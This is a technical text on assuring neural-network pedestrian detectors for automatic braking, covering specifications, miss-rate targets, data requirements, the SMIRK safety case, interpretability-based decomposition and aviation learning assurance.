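| Necessary condition | F(I) = yes ⇒ N(I) | The answer is yes only if the object is less than 2.5 metres tall |
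| Invariant | F(g(I)) = F(I) | Adding snow to the image (g) does not change the answer |
| Equivariant | F(g(I)) = h(F(I)) | Moving the contents of the image 20 pixels to the right (g) moves every box 20 pixels to the right (h) |

The precondition determines which images the postcondition must hold for. If the camera reports a fault, the specification permits any answer, so the team has to write a separate requirement for what the car does in that case.

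These constraints differ in how much they help prevent a hazardous miss. A detector that never reports anyone violates only the sufficient condition. It satisfies the necessary condition because it never answers yes, the invariant because its answer never changes, and the other two formulas that involve boxes because its list of boxes is empty. The constraints it satisfies catch absurd or inconsistent answers, which helps prevent needless braking, but a team that wrote only those would have no requirement to detect anybody.

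Invariants are more useful when combined with labelled images. If people have labelled a pedestrian in a clear image, the detector must find her both there and in a version with added snow. The team has to state the limits of each invariant, because enough snow would hide the pedestrian and a large enough shift would move her out of the image.

Exceptions are another difficulty. Salay and Czarnecki say that their sufficient and necessary conditions hold "with high likelyhood", although a partial specification should have no exceptions. A shop mannequin meets the sufficient condition of having a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, and might make the car brake needlessly. A person on stilts can be taller than 2.5 metres, so the necessary condition on height would require the detector to ignore a real person. The team should therefore look harder for exceptions to necessary conditions than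 to sufficient ones.

Engineers can also write constraints that use context, for example that a pedestrian must be within a certain distance of the road. A statistical constraint, such as the known distribution of people's heights, can reveal that a large set of outputs is suspicious, though it cannot show that any single output is wrong. Engineers can use all these constraints to choose a type of network, generate test images or check outputs while the car is moving, and they can sometimes prove that the trained network satisfies them.

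### The grounding problem

The sufficient condition is the constraint that matters most for the hazard, and it is also the hardest to apply. In formal logic it looks precise:

Pedestrian(I) if I contains h, t, a1, a2, l1 and l2 such that Head(h), Torso(t), Arm(a1), Arm(a2), Leg(l1), Leg(l2), a1 ≠ a2, l1 ≠ l2 and Connected(h, t, a1, a2, l1, l2)

To check whether an image satisfies this formula, a program has to decide which pixels form a leg. Nobody can completely specify a leg, which may be under a long coat, behind a pram or half outside the image. The formula replaces one term with four (head, torso, arm and leg), but engineers cannot define these in terms of pixels either.

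Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, after a related question in cognitive science about how symbols get their meaning. The time-to-collision unit does not have this problem, because its specification reduces to a distance and a speed, which sensors measure.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest using a specification language that is closer to images than logic is. One candidate is a wire-frame drawing of a body that a program can fit to the pixels. Another is the deformable part model, which represents an object as parts joined by flexible links. People can see roughly which shapes such a model accepts. Salay and Czarnecki would accept any language that covers a large set of cases, has a formal meaning, lets people understand its limits and allows automated queries.

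However, engineers partly train a deformable part model from examples, so part of the specification again comes from data. If the model and the network give different results for an image, either could be wrong. The model is closer to a second, more readable detector than to a specification like d/v.

Some constraints avoid most of the problem because they use measurable quantities. An object's height is roughly its height in pixels times its distance, divided by the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a box 100 pixels high at 20 metres corresponds to an object 2 metres high. The team can check the 2.5-metre rule this way if another sensor supplies the distance. The rule does not help against misses, because it is a necessary condition.

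### From a limit per encounter to a target for the network

Because the partial specification doesn't define the correct output for most images, the team also needs a limit on how often the network may be wrong. An illustrative limit for the braking system is 1e-4 misses per encounter. Developers usually measure misses per image, and multiplication may not correctly convert one rate into the other.

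Suppose the camera takes 30 images of a pedestrian in the three seconds before the last point at which full braking can stop the car in time. If the detector misses her in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses her in all 30 is 0.1^30, or 1e-30, which is implausibly low for such a mediocre detector.

The calculation is wrong because misses persist from image to image, like a monitor's false alarms. If a pedestrian's coat blends into a hedge in one image, it will probably do so in the next. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let s be the probability that the detector misses her in an image, given that it missed her in the one before. The probability that it misses her in all 30 is then:

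P = 0.1 × s^29

| s | Average run of misses | Encounters in which the detector misses every image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent misses) | 1.1 images | 1e-30 |
| 0.8 | 5 images, or half a second | 1.5e-4 |
| 0.9 | 10 images, or one second | 4.7e-3 |
| 1 | The whole encounter | 0.1 |

The miss rate per image is 10% in every row. Runs of misses that last half a second on average are enough to exceed the limit of 1e-4.

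The detector can also miss certain people more often than others. Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user, and the detector never recognises wheelchair users. This adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate per image, which testers would hardly notice. But the detector misses at least 1 encounter in 1,000, which is ten times the limit.

#### A derivation from aviation

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a target per image from a limit on the whole system. In the paper's example, a network looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis so that the system can warn the pilots. A failure of the warning would have minor effects, so aviation rules allow it a probability of 1e-3 per flight hour. Pai uses an earlier fault tree (a diagram of how component failures combine) that reserves 4e-4 per flight for signs the network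 fails to confirm. An aircraft passes two signs per flight on average, so he halves this to 2e-4 per sign.

The system examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the miss rate per image, and misses are independent, the probability of failure is:

P = Σ C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12

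Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images the network misses. The sum reaches 2e-4 at p = 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, where the sum is about 5e-5.

The result depends heavily on the details. Pai notes that an earlier assessment of the same system by Dmitriev and colleagues used a different probability distribution, allowed a miss rate of 0.19, and required 5 detections for confirmation. In Pai's formula, those values give a failure probability of about 4e-4, twice the limit.

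Pai acknowledges that the 12 images are not independent, but argues that he assumes independence only to set the requirements and that engineers must not assume it when verifying them. But if misses persisted through all 12 images, a network with a miss rate of 0.1 per image would fail to confirm 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the limit. His claim that the requirements meet the system's limit "by construction" therefore does not hold for the per-image requirement alone. His list also includes the limit of 2e-4 for the whole encounter, so a team that tests both requirements on realistic sequences would notice the problem.

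His derivation also leaves out false detections, and he warns that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. Still, few published alternatives exist. According to Pai, a 2025 survey by Roudposhti and Hawkins of the University of York covers safety requirements for machine learning but does not specifically address how to derive them from a system's safety objectives.

#### What the braking team can write instead

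The braking team can avoid the conversion by stating its requirement per encounter:

- Before the last point at which full braking can stop the car, the detector shall report the pedestrian in at least three consecutive images. It may fail to do so in at most 1 encounter in 10,000.
- For each listed group, such as wheelchair users and small children, it may fail in at most 1 encounter in 1,000.

The three images and the limit per group are illustrative, and the first limit changes if a radar channel shares the task. The second requirement is necessary because even an average over encounters can hide a high miss rate in a rare group. If a group accounts for 1 encounter in 100,000, the detector could miss every member of it and use up only a tenth of the overall limit.

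Developers can still track the miss rate per image to check quickly whether a new version is better, but it should not be the only number in the safety requirement.

### Data requirements for the braking network

Data requirements specify the part of the detector's task that no formula describes. Salay and Czarnecki want the data to cover the whole range of inputs, with more examples where a mistake would be more dangerous. They suggest methods from ordinary software testing, such as dividing inputs into classes that should produce similar behaviour and adding cases at the boundaries between them.

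*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a worked example of such requirements for SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. It groups them by whether they concern the relevance, completeness, balance or accuracy of the data. The table adapts this approach to the braking network, with illustrative numbers.

| Topic | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Camera | All images come from the production camera, mounted at its production height and angle |
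| Operational design domain (ODD) | The data includes daylight, dusk and street-lit darkness, each in dry weather and in rain, on roads with a limit of up to 50 km/h |
| Coverage | Each combination of three light levels, two kinds of weather and four directions of walking contains at least 200 separate encounters |
| Boundaries | Each combination includes pedestrians who first become visible close to the last point at which the car can stop |
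| Rare cases | The data contains at least 500 encounters each with wheelchair users, small children, people lying in the road and people stepping out from behind parked vehicles |
| Label accuracy | Each box contains the whole visible person and is at most 10% larger in each dimension than the smallest box that would |
| Missing labels | Annotators overlook at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000 |
| Separation | All images of one encounter belong to the same data set, either training or testing |

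The ODD is the set of conditions in which the network is meant to work. The coverage requirement defines 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations and therefore requires at least 4,800 encounters. Every added attribute multiplies the number of combinations. Ten attributes of three values each would give 59,049, so a team has to choose which attributes to combine.

The requirements are based on encounters rather than images because 30 images of one person crossing a road are not independent examples. Pai calculates that testers need at least 26,393 independent samples to estimate his miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points. If the 12 images of each sign are nearly identical, they could need almost that many separate approaches to a sign.

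The limit on missing labels depends on the safety target. If annotators overlook a pedestrian in a test image and the detector does too, the test counts the detector's answer as correct. Annotators and detectors may both overlook someone in dark clothing at night. A team that wants to confirm a miss rate of 1e-4 needs a labelling error rate far below that.

Vague wording makes a data requirement impossible to check. Borg and colleagues adapted many of their requirements from an earlier paper on pedestrian detection, replacing the word "sufficient" with specific ranges, such as distances from 10 to 100 metres. They also link each data requirement to the safety requirements it supports. Learning assurance covers how to collect data that meets these requirements and how to check it.

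### SMIRK, a public safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, but SMIRK's code, data, requirements and test results are all public. The team followed AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on safety cases for machine learning, which prescribes 34 documents and other items of evidence.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a network with about 7.5 million weights checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a safety cage examines the image. The safety cage is a runtime monitor whose main part is a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. The car brakes only if the safety cage accepts the image. Borg and colleagues had already recommended safety cages and simulated system tests for vehicles with neural networks in their 2018 review.

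The ODD is deliberately small. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight at speeds of up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed. The team identified the same two hazards as in the running example, a missed pedestrian and needless braking, and wrote a requirement for each. It then refined these requirements into six performance requirements and four robustness requirements, one of which is that the network must recognise pedestrians regardless of their size.

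This table gives the results of the independent test for four of the performance requirements:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

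SMIRK also met its requirements for speed and for locating pedestrians. The network alone produced too many false detections, mostly of children and of pyramids that the team used as harmless obstacles. The safety cage rejected all the pyramids. Some detections of children counted as false only because the predicted box overlapped too little with the correct one, and braking would still have been right in those cases.

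The percentage of correct detections is calculated over all images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect network would have scored only about 96%. The 93% limit comes from an example in AMLAS. The team checked that it was workable for SMIRK, but nobody derived it from a tolerable accident rate. Pai similarly criticizes the earlier paper from which SMIRK took many of its requirements for explaining little about how its numbers follow from safety objectives.

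SMIRK's data also confirm that misses tend to cluster within image sequences. Within 80 metres, the network alone misses about 0.14% of pedestrians. If these misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses. The measured share is 0.13%, roughly 70 times as high.

### Met requirements and remaining hazards

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but their results show several ways a system can meet a requirement and still leave pedestrians in danger.

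The system test is the clearest example. SMIRK passed all 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, even though the car hit the pedestrian in two of them. The safety requirement was to start emergency braking when a collision was imminent, and SMIRK did so at the first possible moment every time. In one of the collisions, a woman 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h), and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s. With the braking figures from the running example (a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s²), it would still have hit her, but at about 8.5 m/s. A requirement on the speed at impact would have revealed this problem, but no requirement on the network could have, because the network had worked correctly.

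The specification requires that 99% of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, but the testers applied a limit of 97%. With the safety cage, SMIRK achieved 97.7%, so it passed the test but did not meet the requirement as written. Without the cage, the network would have met the 99% limit.

Within 50 metres, the safety cage increased the number of misses from 165 to 2,927. That is 3.2% of images over all pedestrians, still below the limit of 7%. But about 92% of the added misses involve one of the three kinds of pedestrian in the test data, the male road worker. Each kind appears in almost the same number of images, so the system misses him in about 8% of the images that show him within 50 metres, which is above the limit. The team published a separate check of the requirements for children, whom it considered the most difficult group, but not for the road worker.

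The likely cause is the training data. The complete data set meets the requirement to include every type of pedestrian in the ODD, but the team trained the networks on only three of the eight figures and kept the road worker and the child for the final test. This makes the test more demanding, but it also means that the safety cage had not been trained on anyone in work clothes. A requirement to include all types should specify whether it applies to the training data, the test data or both.

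Under SMIRK's rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", if the safety cage rejects an object in one image, it keeps rejecting that object whatever later images show. A false rejection before the car starts to brake can therefore prevent braking for the whole encounter, whereas an ordinary miss lasts only until the network recognises the pedestrian. Counting misses per image does not capture this difference. The rule did no harm in the 25 scenarios, because the car braked immediately in each.

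The team preferred a missed pedestrian to needless braking because it judged that a driver can usually brake if SMIRK does not, but cannot counteract braking that SMIRK starts by mistake. The same safety cage would be much harder to justify in a driverless car, where nobody can take over.

The test scenarios also covered less than the paper claims. The possible values for position, distance, appearance, speed and direction give 2,430 combinations. The team reduced these to 25 scenarios that are supposed to include every pair of values at least once. But six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario can include only one of them. For example, no scenario has a child moving straight towards the car.

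The safety case leaves out much of what a real car would need. It covers only the machine-learning component and assumes that engineers have assigned it the right requirements. If the radar misses a pedestrian, the network never processes the image. The simulator also gives all pedestrians the same radar signature. The paper notes that nothing appears in a simulated scene unless a script puts it there, so the network has been shown very few of the objects it might mistake for people. The safety case excludes deliberate attacks, and the paper states that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

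## Building or finding inspectable parts inside the network

The SMIRK team wrote requirements for its pedestrian network as a whole and tested it from the outside. Other researchers have tried to divide networks into parts that engineers could specify and review like software units, either by building the parts in before training or by looking for them in a trained network.

To take the place of a software unit, a part would have to meet five needs. The time-to-collision unit meets them all:

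- Function: an engineer can write down what the part should do.
- Interface: the part has defined inputs and outputs.
- Testing: testers can run the part alone and tell whether its output is right.
- Isolation: the part affects the rest of the system only through its interface, so engineers can change it without looking for side effects elsewhere.
- Stability: the part keeps its function in the next release unless somebody changes it on purpose.

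A network's own layers don't meet all five needs. A layer takes in one list of numbers and returns another, and testers can run it alone, but nobody can say which list it should return for a given photograph.

### Several small networks instead of one

The most direct way to get inspectable parts is to train several small networks and connect them with code. The braking team could train one network to detect people who are walking or standing and another to detect wheelchair users, and have the car brake if either network detects someone.

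Unlike a single detector, this design lets a supplier retrain the wheelchair network without changing any weight in the other, so the evidence about walking pedestrians remains valid. It also produces more false alarms. If each network wrongly reports a person in 1 image in 10,000, and the errors never coincide, ten specialist networks together do so in 1 image in 1,000. At 10 images a second, that is 36 false alarms an hour.

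Ten networks also need more computing power. Developers often reduce this by sharing early layers among the networks, but then retraining for wheelchair users changes the shared layers and can affect how the car responds to everyone. In a mixture of experts, a related design, a learned switch sends each input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Training determines what each expert specialises in, so developers cannot write its specification in advance. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, class such designs as structural decomposition, which gives few guarantees about behaviour.

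Even fully separate networks take the decomposition only one level further. "Wheelchair user" is no easier to specify than "pedestrian".

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model makes a network base its answer on a list of properties that people have named. One network, g, turns the image x into a score for each concept, and another, f, turns the scores into the answer:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

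For the detector, the concepts might be "has a head", "is upright", "sits in a wheelchair" and "is partly hidden". People have to label every concept in the training images. Engineers can train f on these labels independently of g, or train both together. Joint training minimises the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, where λ sets how much the concept error counts.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the model in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the test photographs, compared with 19.9% for the bottleneck model when its two networks were trained together and 24.0% when they were trained independently. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck model was no less accurate than an ordinary network. Any loss of accuracy therefore depends on whether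 the chosen concepts contain what the task needs. The bottleneck lets an engineer correct a wrong concept by hand and see whether the answer changes.

Concepts can also carry information beyond what their names describe, a problem called leakage. Each score is a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no, so if the wheelchair score tends to be 0.03 in daylight and 0.07 at night, f can learn to infer the time of day from it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the effect in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images showed only other digits, so both concepts were always false, yet the network did much better than guessing.

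Rounding each score to yes or no removes most of this channel. Ten rounded concepts can form only 1,024 combinations, and engineers could check f on every one of them. But rounding also discards information about the detector's uncertainty, which the braking component may need. The network g still has to find a head in the pixels, so the grounding problem remains.

### Decision trees copied from a network

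Extracting readable rules from a trained network is an older idea, and Salay and colleagues trace such work to the 1990s. A well-known example is the TREPAN algorithm, which Craven and Shavlik (1996) describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

TREPAN builds a decision tree by querying the network. It generates many inputs, records the network's outputs, and looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates them. A question can take the form "do at least three of these five conditions hold?" The algorithm then repeats the search within each branch. On four small tasks, the trees' outputs matched those of their networks in about 86% to 96% of test cases.

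The illustrative limit for the braking system is one miss in 10,000 encounters. A tree that agrees with the network in only 96% of cases cannot show where such rare misses occur. The tree's questions must also be ones a reviewer can understand. A reviewer cannot interpret a condition on the brightness of pixel 40,217, and the condition applies to a different part of the pedestrian if she moves slightly to the left.

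Decision trees suit networks with a few measured inputs, such as networks for aircraft collision avoidance. If the tree is accurate enough, engineers can install it instead of the network and review it as ordinary software. If the network stays in the vehicle, the tree only approximates it.

### Cutting a classifier into modules

Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, tried to cut a trained network into pieces, one for each class it recognises. They used 16 small networks that sorted images of digits, letters, Japanese characters or clothes into ten classes. Each network had one to four hidden layers of 49 units.

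To make a module for the digit 0, the program runs the network on images of zeros and removes the connections of units that stay inactive. The remaining network classifies every image as 0, because it lacks the connections for recognising other digits. The program therefore runs images of other digits and restores the connections they use most. Finally, it merges the nine other outputs into one, "not 0". All ten modules then run on each new image. If exactly one module classifies the image as its own digit, that digit is the answer; otherwise, the answer is the digit of the module with the highest probability.

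In 9 of the 16 cases, the reassembled modules were at least as accurate as the original network, and the average loss was only 0.01 percentage points. Some individual changes were much larger. One digit network's accuracy fell from 98.47% to 96.33%, which more than doubled its errors, while a letter network gained 3.45 points.

The modules also overlap substantially. Pan and Rajan measured this with the Jaccard index, which is 0 if two modules have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical, and found averages from 0.40 to 0.75. Another version of the algorithm nearly eliminated the overlap in 14 networks, but none of these then classified more than about 23% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The two networks that still worked were the two whose modules still overlapped heavily.

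Modules were also less reliable on similar classes. When Pan and Rajan combined only the T-shirt and shirt modules, the pair was right 52.4% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a network trained on just those two classes. A follow-up, *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021), extended the method to convolutional networks, which engineers commonly use for images. Accuracy fell by 1.77%.

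#### A stricter test

Lee and colleagues object that a split can preserve average accuracy and still change the network's answers in borderline cases. They looked at the 20% of test inputs for which the original network's two highest scores were closest. On these, the reassembled modules must agree with the original at least 90% of the time. Any two modules may share at most half of the units they use between them, and each must drop at least 30% of the network's units. A program builds the modules by keeping the network's weights frozen and learning which units to switch off for each class.

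Only one of four combinations of network and task passed: a small language network that sorts texts into 14 categories, which disagreed with the original in 5.2% of borderline cases. The same type of network failed on a four-category news task, with 21.3% disagreement. Both image networks, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed on a set of small photographs. The modules could preserve their borderline answers only if they used nearly the same units.

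The single pass is also weaker than it looks. Each module kept half of the units, and two halves chosen at random would have an overlap of 1/3. The largest overlap Lee and colleagues measured was 0.36, which rules out near-copies but doesn't show that the units divide naturally by function. One module disagreed with the original network in 51% of borderline cases, and the modules passed together only because the others' scores compensated. Under a standard that requires testing each module against its own specification, that module would fail.

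Lee and colleagues attribute the failures in vision to image networks spreading information about a class across many shared features. This explanation is plausible, but results from two networks on one set of photographs are weak evidence for a general rule.

Splitting the network by class would not help the braking system much, because its detector has only one class that matters. The "pedestrian" module would have the same unspecified task as the whole network.

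### Features in the activations

Newer methods are designed to find parts smaller than a class. Sparse autoencoders are used to find them in a layer's activations, the numbers the layer outputs for a particular input. They are based on the theory that a network can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature across many units, which is called superposition. A single unit is then hard to interpret because it contributes to several features.

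*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes how a sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. An encoder E converts the activations a into a longer list z, in which most entries are zero. A decoder D rebuilds the activations from that list. In a common version, training minimises:

‖a − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = E(a)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises large or numerous entries in z. Each entry is a candidate feature. A researcher looks at the images that activate it most strongly and gives it a name, perhaps "lower legs".

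*From Approximation to Emergence* explains that, without further assumptions, no method of this kind can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. If every seated person in the braking team's images is in a wheelchair, the autoencoder may find one feature for both the seated person and the wheels. A reviewer could not then tell which of them the detector recognises.

A named feature is also only an intermediate value, like a variable in a program whose code is hidden. A reviewer can learn from it what the network has computed, but not how.

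### Components of the weights

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find inspectable parts by splitting a network's weights into components. The components should add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method with these goals, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced another.

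Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a small but complete language model. They work at Goodfire, the company that developed the method, and at other research organisations. They write each table of weights W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term measures how strongly one pattern, v, is present in the layer's input and adds another pattern, u, to its output in proportion. Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. A second network estimates the importance g of each component for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training program multiplies each component by a factor between g and 1, so an important component stays intact while an unimportant one may shrink or vanish. The output should hardly change, whatever the factors. The earlier method set them at random, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues also search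 for the combination that changes the output most.

Their model has four layers and 67 million weights. They found about 10,000 active components, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. Many had a recognisable role, such as responding to closing brackets. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each component, the review would take about five months, which could be reasonable for a safety project. But it would not cover interactions between components, and 10,000 components form about 50 million pairs.

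When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components with some estimated importance, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the readable components leave out much of what it learned later.

The search for damaging combinations directly tests isolation. On a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the output differed from the original's by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and by 40.2 after 320 steps. Some sets of supposedly unimportant components therefore have a drastic effect when an algorithm removes or shrinks them together. An engineer cannot safely ignore these components, although the result doesn't predict a failure on the road, where nobody removes components from a car's network.

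Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal, because some of these effects appear only in extremely rare combinations. That is reasonable for producing a short description of a model, but an assessor would still want to know how rare those combinations are.

In another experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing one component by hand. This is the closest any of these methods comes to repairing a software unit, though they call it a proof of concept and leave vision models to future work. Size alone may not be the obstacle to applying it to vision models, since SMIRK's pedestrian network has only about 7.5 million weights.

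### Does retraining rearrange the parts?

A part that disappears at the next release is of little use in a design document. Salay and colleagues claimed in 2017 that retraining can change a network's structure arbitrarily. They reasoned that training can end at any of many good solutions with very different weights, but they reported no experiment to support the claim.

Comparing weights directly exaggerates the difference between two networks. If two units in a layer swap places and keep their connections, their weights appear in new positions, but the network computes the same function. A layer of 49 units can be in about 6 × 10⁶² different orders. Engineers can also multiply a unit's input by a positive number s and divide its output by s without changing the function, because max(0, sz) = s × max(0, z).

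A fairer comparison matches units by what they respond to. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) did this with image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. Some features appeared reliably in several networks, and others did not. "Arbitrarily" is therefore too strong, but a list of parts written for one network would be partly wrong for another. The experiment varied the starting weights but not the images, so it tests the 2017 claim only indirectly.

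Whether an extraction tool gives the same answer twice is a separate question. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on the same unchanged network, with the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. An algorithm then matched each feature in one autoencoder with its best counterpart in the other. A pair counted as shared if the two features had similar encoder vectors and similar decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

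The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% on the much larger Llama 3 8B. With nine autoencoders on the smaller model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with autoencoder size. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent. Earlier studies with smaller autoencoders had found more than 90% agreement.

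The network was the same throughout, so these results do not support the 2017 claim, but they make it harder to test. Suppose the braking team extracts features from two releases of its detector and only 40% match. Two extractions from a single release might match no better. The team would have to run the tool several times on each release and match features by the images that activate them. It could attribute the difference to retraining only if features differed more between releases than between runs on the same release.

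If the parts are not stable, a team can also extract and review them again for every release. But it then loses the main benefit of stable parts, which is being able to reuse old evidence for whatever has not changed.

### The approaches against the five needs

The table rates each approach as a source of software units for the detector. "Unproven" means that the experiments above don't settle the matter.

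| Approach | Function | Interface | Testing | Isolation | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained networks | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they share no layers | Yes, for the division into networks |
| Concept bottleneck | Partly | Yes | Yes, with labelled concepts | No, if scores leak | Yes, for the list of concepts |
| Extracted tree | Yes, for the tree | Yes, for the tree | Yes, for the tree | No, if the network stays in use | Unproven |
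| One module per class | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly, as modules duplicate each other's content | Unproven |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unproven | Unproven, and the tool itself varies |
| Weight components | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Unproven |

The parts that engineers build in do better because people choose their boundaries before training, so their names and interfaces stay the same after retraining even though the weights behind them change. No approach gives the detector a complete specification. A weight component comes closest mathematically, since the patterns u and v define its function exactly, but no safety requirement refers to either pattern.

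### Finding faults with partial insight

A reviewer looking for faults needs only some of the network's parts to be readable, which is much less than a reviewer needs to approve a design. Salay and Czarnecki point out that someone walking through a trained pedestrian classifier could spot "bad logic" without a specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians.

Suppose a reviewer finds a feature that raises the detector's score whenever the stripes of a zebra crossing are in view, and suspects that the detector relies on the stripes. Testers then record 2,000 encounters with pedestrians on crossings and 2,000 elsewhere, in otherwise similar conditions. If the detector misses nobody on the crossings and 20 people elsewhere, the fault is real. The evidence comes from the test, so it holds whether or not another autoencoder would have found the same feature.

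The inconsistency that Paulo and Belrose found between autoencoders can help a reviewer search for faults. Many of the features that only one autoencoder found had clear explanations, so a single run probably misses some that the reviewer would want to see. Using several runs gives her more possible faults to test for. A search that finds nothing is still weak evidence of safety, because a fault may lie in a feature that no run separated or in a combination of features that nobody examined.

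Partial insight into a network also helps after an accident. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish global interpretability, which covers the whole model, from local interpretability, which covers a single decision. If the test car hits the dummy, a local explanation may suggest that the detector mistook the dummy's legs for a fence. Engineers can check this by removing the fence and repeating the test. They then know which images to collect before retraining.

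In the safety case, the zebra-crossing fault would lead to a new data requirement and a permanent test, both linked to the pedestrian hazard. The gap analysis would still record the unit design clause as not met.

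## Assuring the data and training in place of the missing design levels

The braking team still has no unit design to show an assessor. As a substitute, newer guidance has engineers break down the work of producing the network instead of the network itself. They define the conditions of use, specify and collect data, train and freeze a model, describe it exactly, and write code from the description. Each step has an output that somebody can check before the next step begins.

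The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the resulting evidence learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper defines this as planned and systematic actions to show that errors in a data-driven learning process have been found and corrected. The trained component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to new data and be robust. EASA keeps the usual requirements-based approach for the overall system and changes only the design layers that depend on learning. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explained that it does this because engineers may be unable to describe the behaviour of these components fully by passing requirements down from level to level.

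### Following one requirement from the ODD to the code

One of the braking team's requirements is that the detector may fail to report wheelchair users in time in no more than 1 of 1,000 encounters. The table traces this requirement through the substitute chain.

| Link | Content for this requirement | What reviewers or testers check |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Wheelchair users at stated distances, in three light levels and two kinds of weather | The ODD covers every condition in which the braking function is active |
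| Data requirement | A minimum number of encounters with wheelchair users | The requirement follows from the ODD, and the number is large enough |
| Data set | Recorded and labelled encounters | The counts and labels are right, and no encounter is in both the training and the test data |
| Training run | Program, settings, library versions and random starting weights | The record is complete, and training ended at a sensible point |
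| Frozen model | A file of weights with a version number | The model meets the limit on encounters it was not trained on |
| Model description | Every arithmetic operation, its order and its number format | A programmer can write the code without further information |
| Inference code | The program that runs the model in the car | The code computes what the description states |

At the top of this chain, aviation guidance distinguishes the operational domain, which applies to the whole system, from the ODD, which applies to the learned component and is more detailed. For the car, the operational domain might be "roads with a limit of up to 50 km/h". The ODD has to describe this in terms of what the camera sees. At 50 km/h, the car needs 16 metres to stop and covers another 42 metres in the three seconds before it must brake, so the detector has to detect people between 16 and 58 metres away.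 With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a wheelchair user with a seated height of 1.3 metres is about 80 pixels tall at 16 metres and 22 pixels tall at 58 metres. If the training images show wheelchair users only at heights of 40 pixels or more, a reviewer can see the gap before anyone trains a network.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes a procedure for deriving the detailed ODD and applies it to PyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others written for the same use. The added detail gives reviewers more to check but doesn't show that the ODD is complete.

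At the next link, a reviewer can find a weakness in the team's documents with simple arithmetic. The data requirements call for at least 500 encounters with wheelchair users. Suppose the team uses all 500 for testing and accepts the detector only if it misses nobody. A detector that fails in 1 encounter in 500, twice the limit, would still pass with a probability of 0.998^500, or 37%. To reduce this to 5%, the team needs about 1,500 test encounters, plus others for training, so the requirement has to change.

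Reviewers of the data set compare a sample of labels with the images and count the encounters in each group. If an AI tool drew the boxes, they also have to decide how far to trust it. EASA proposes that such a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check in safety-related work, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This would apply to a team that lets a network label a million images and inspects 2,000 of them.

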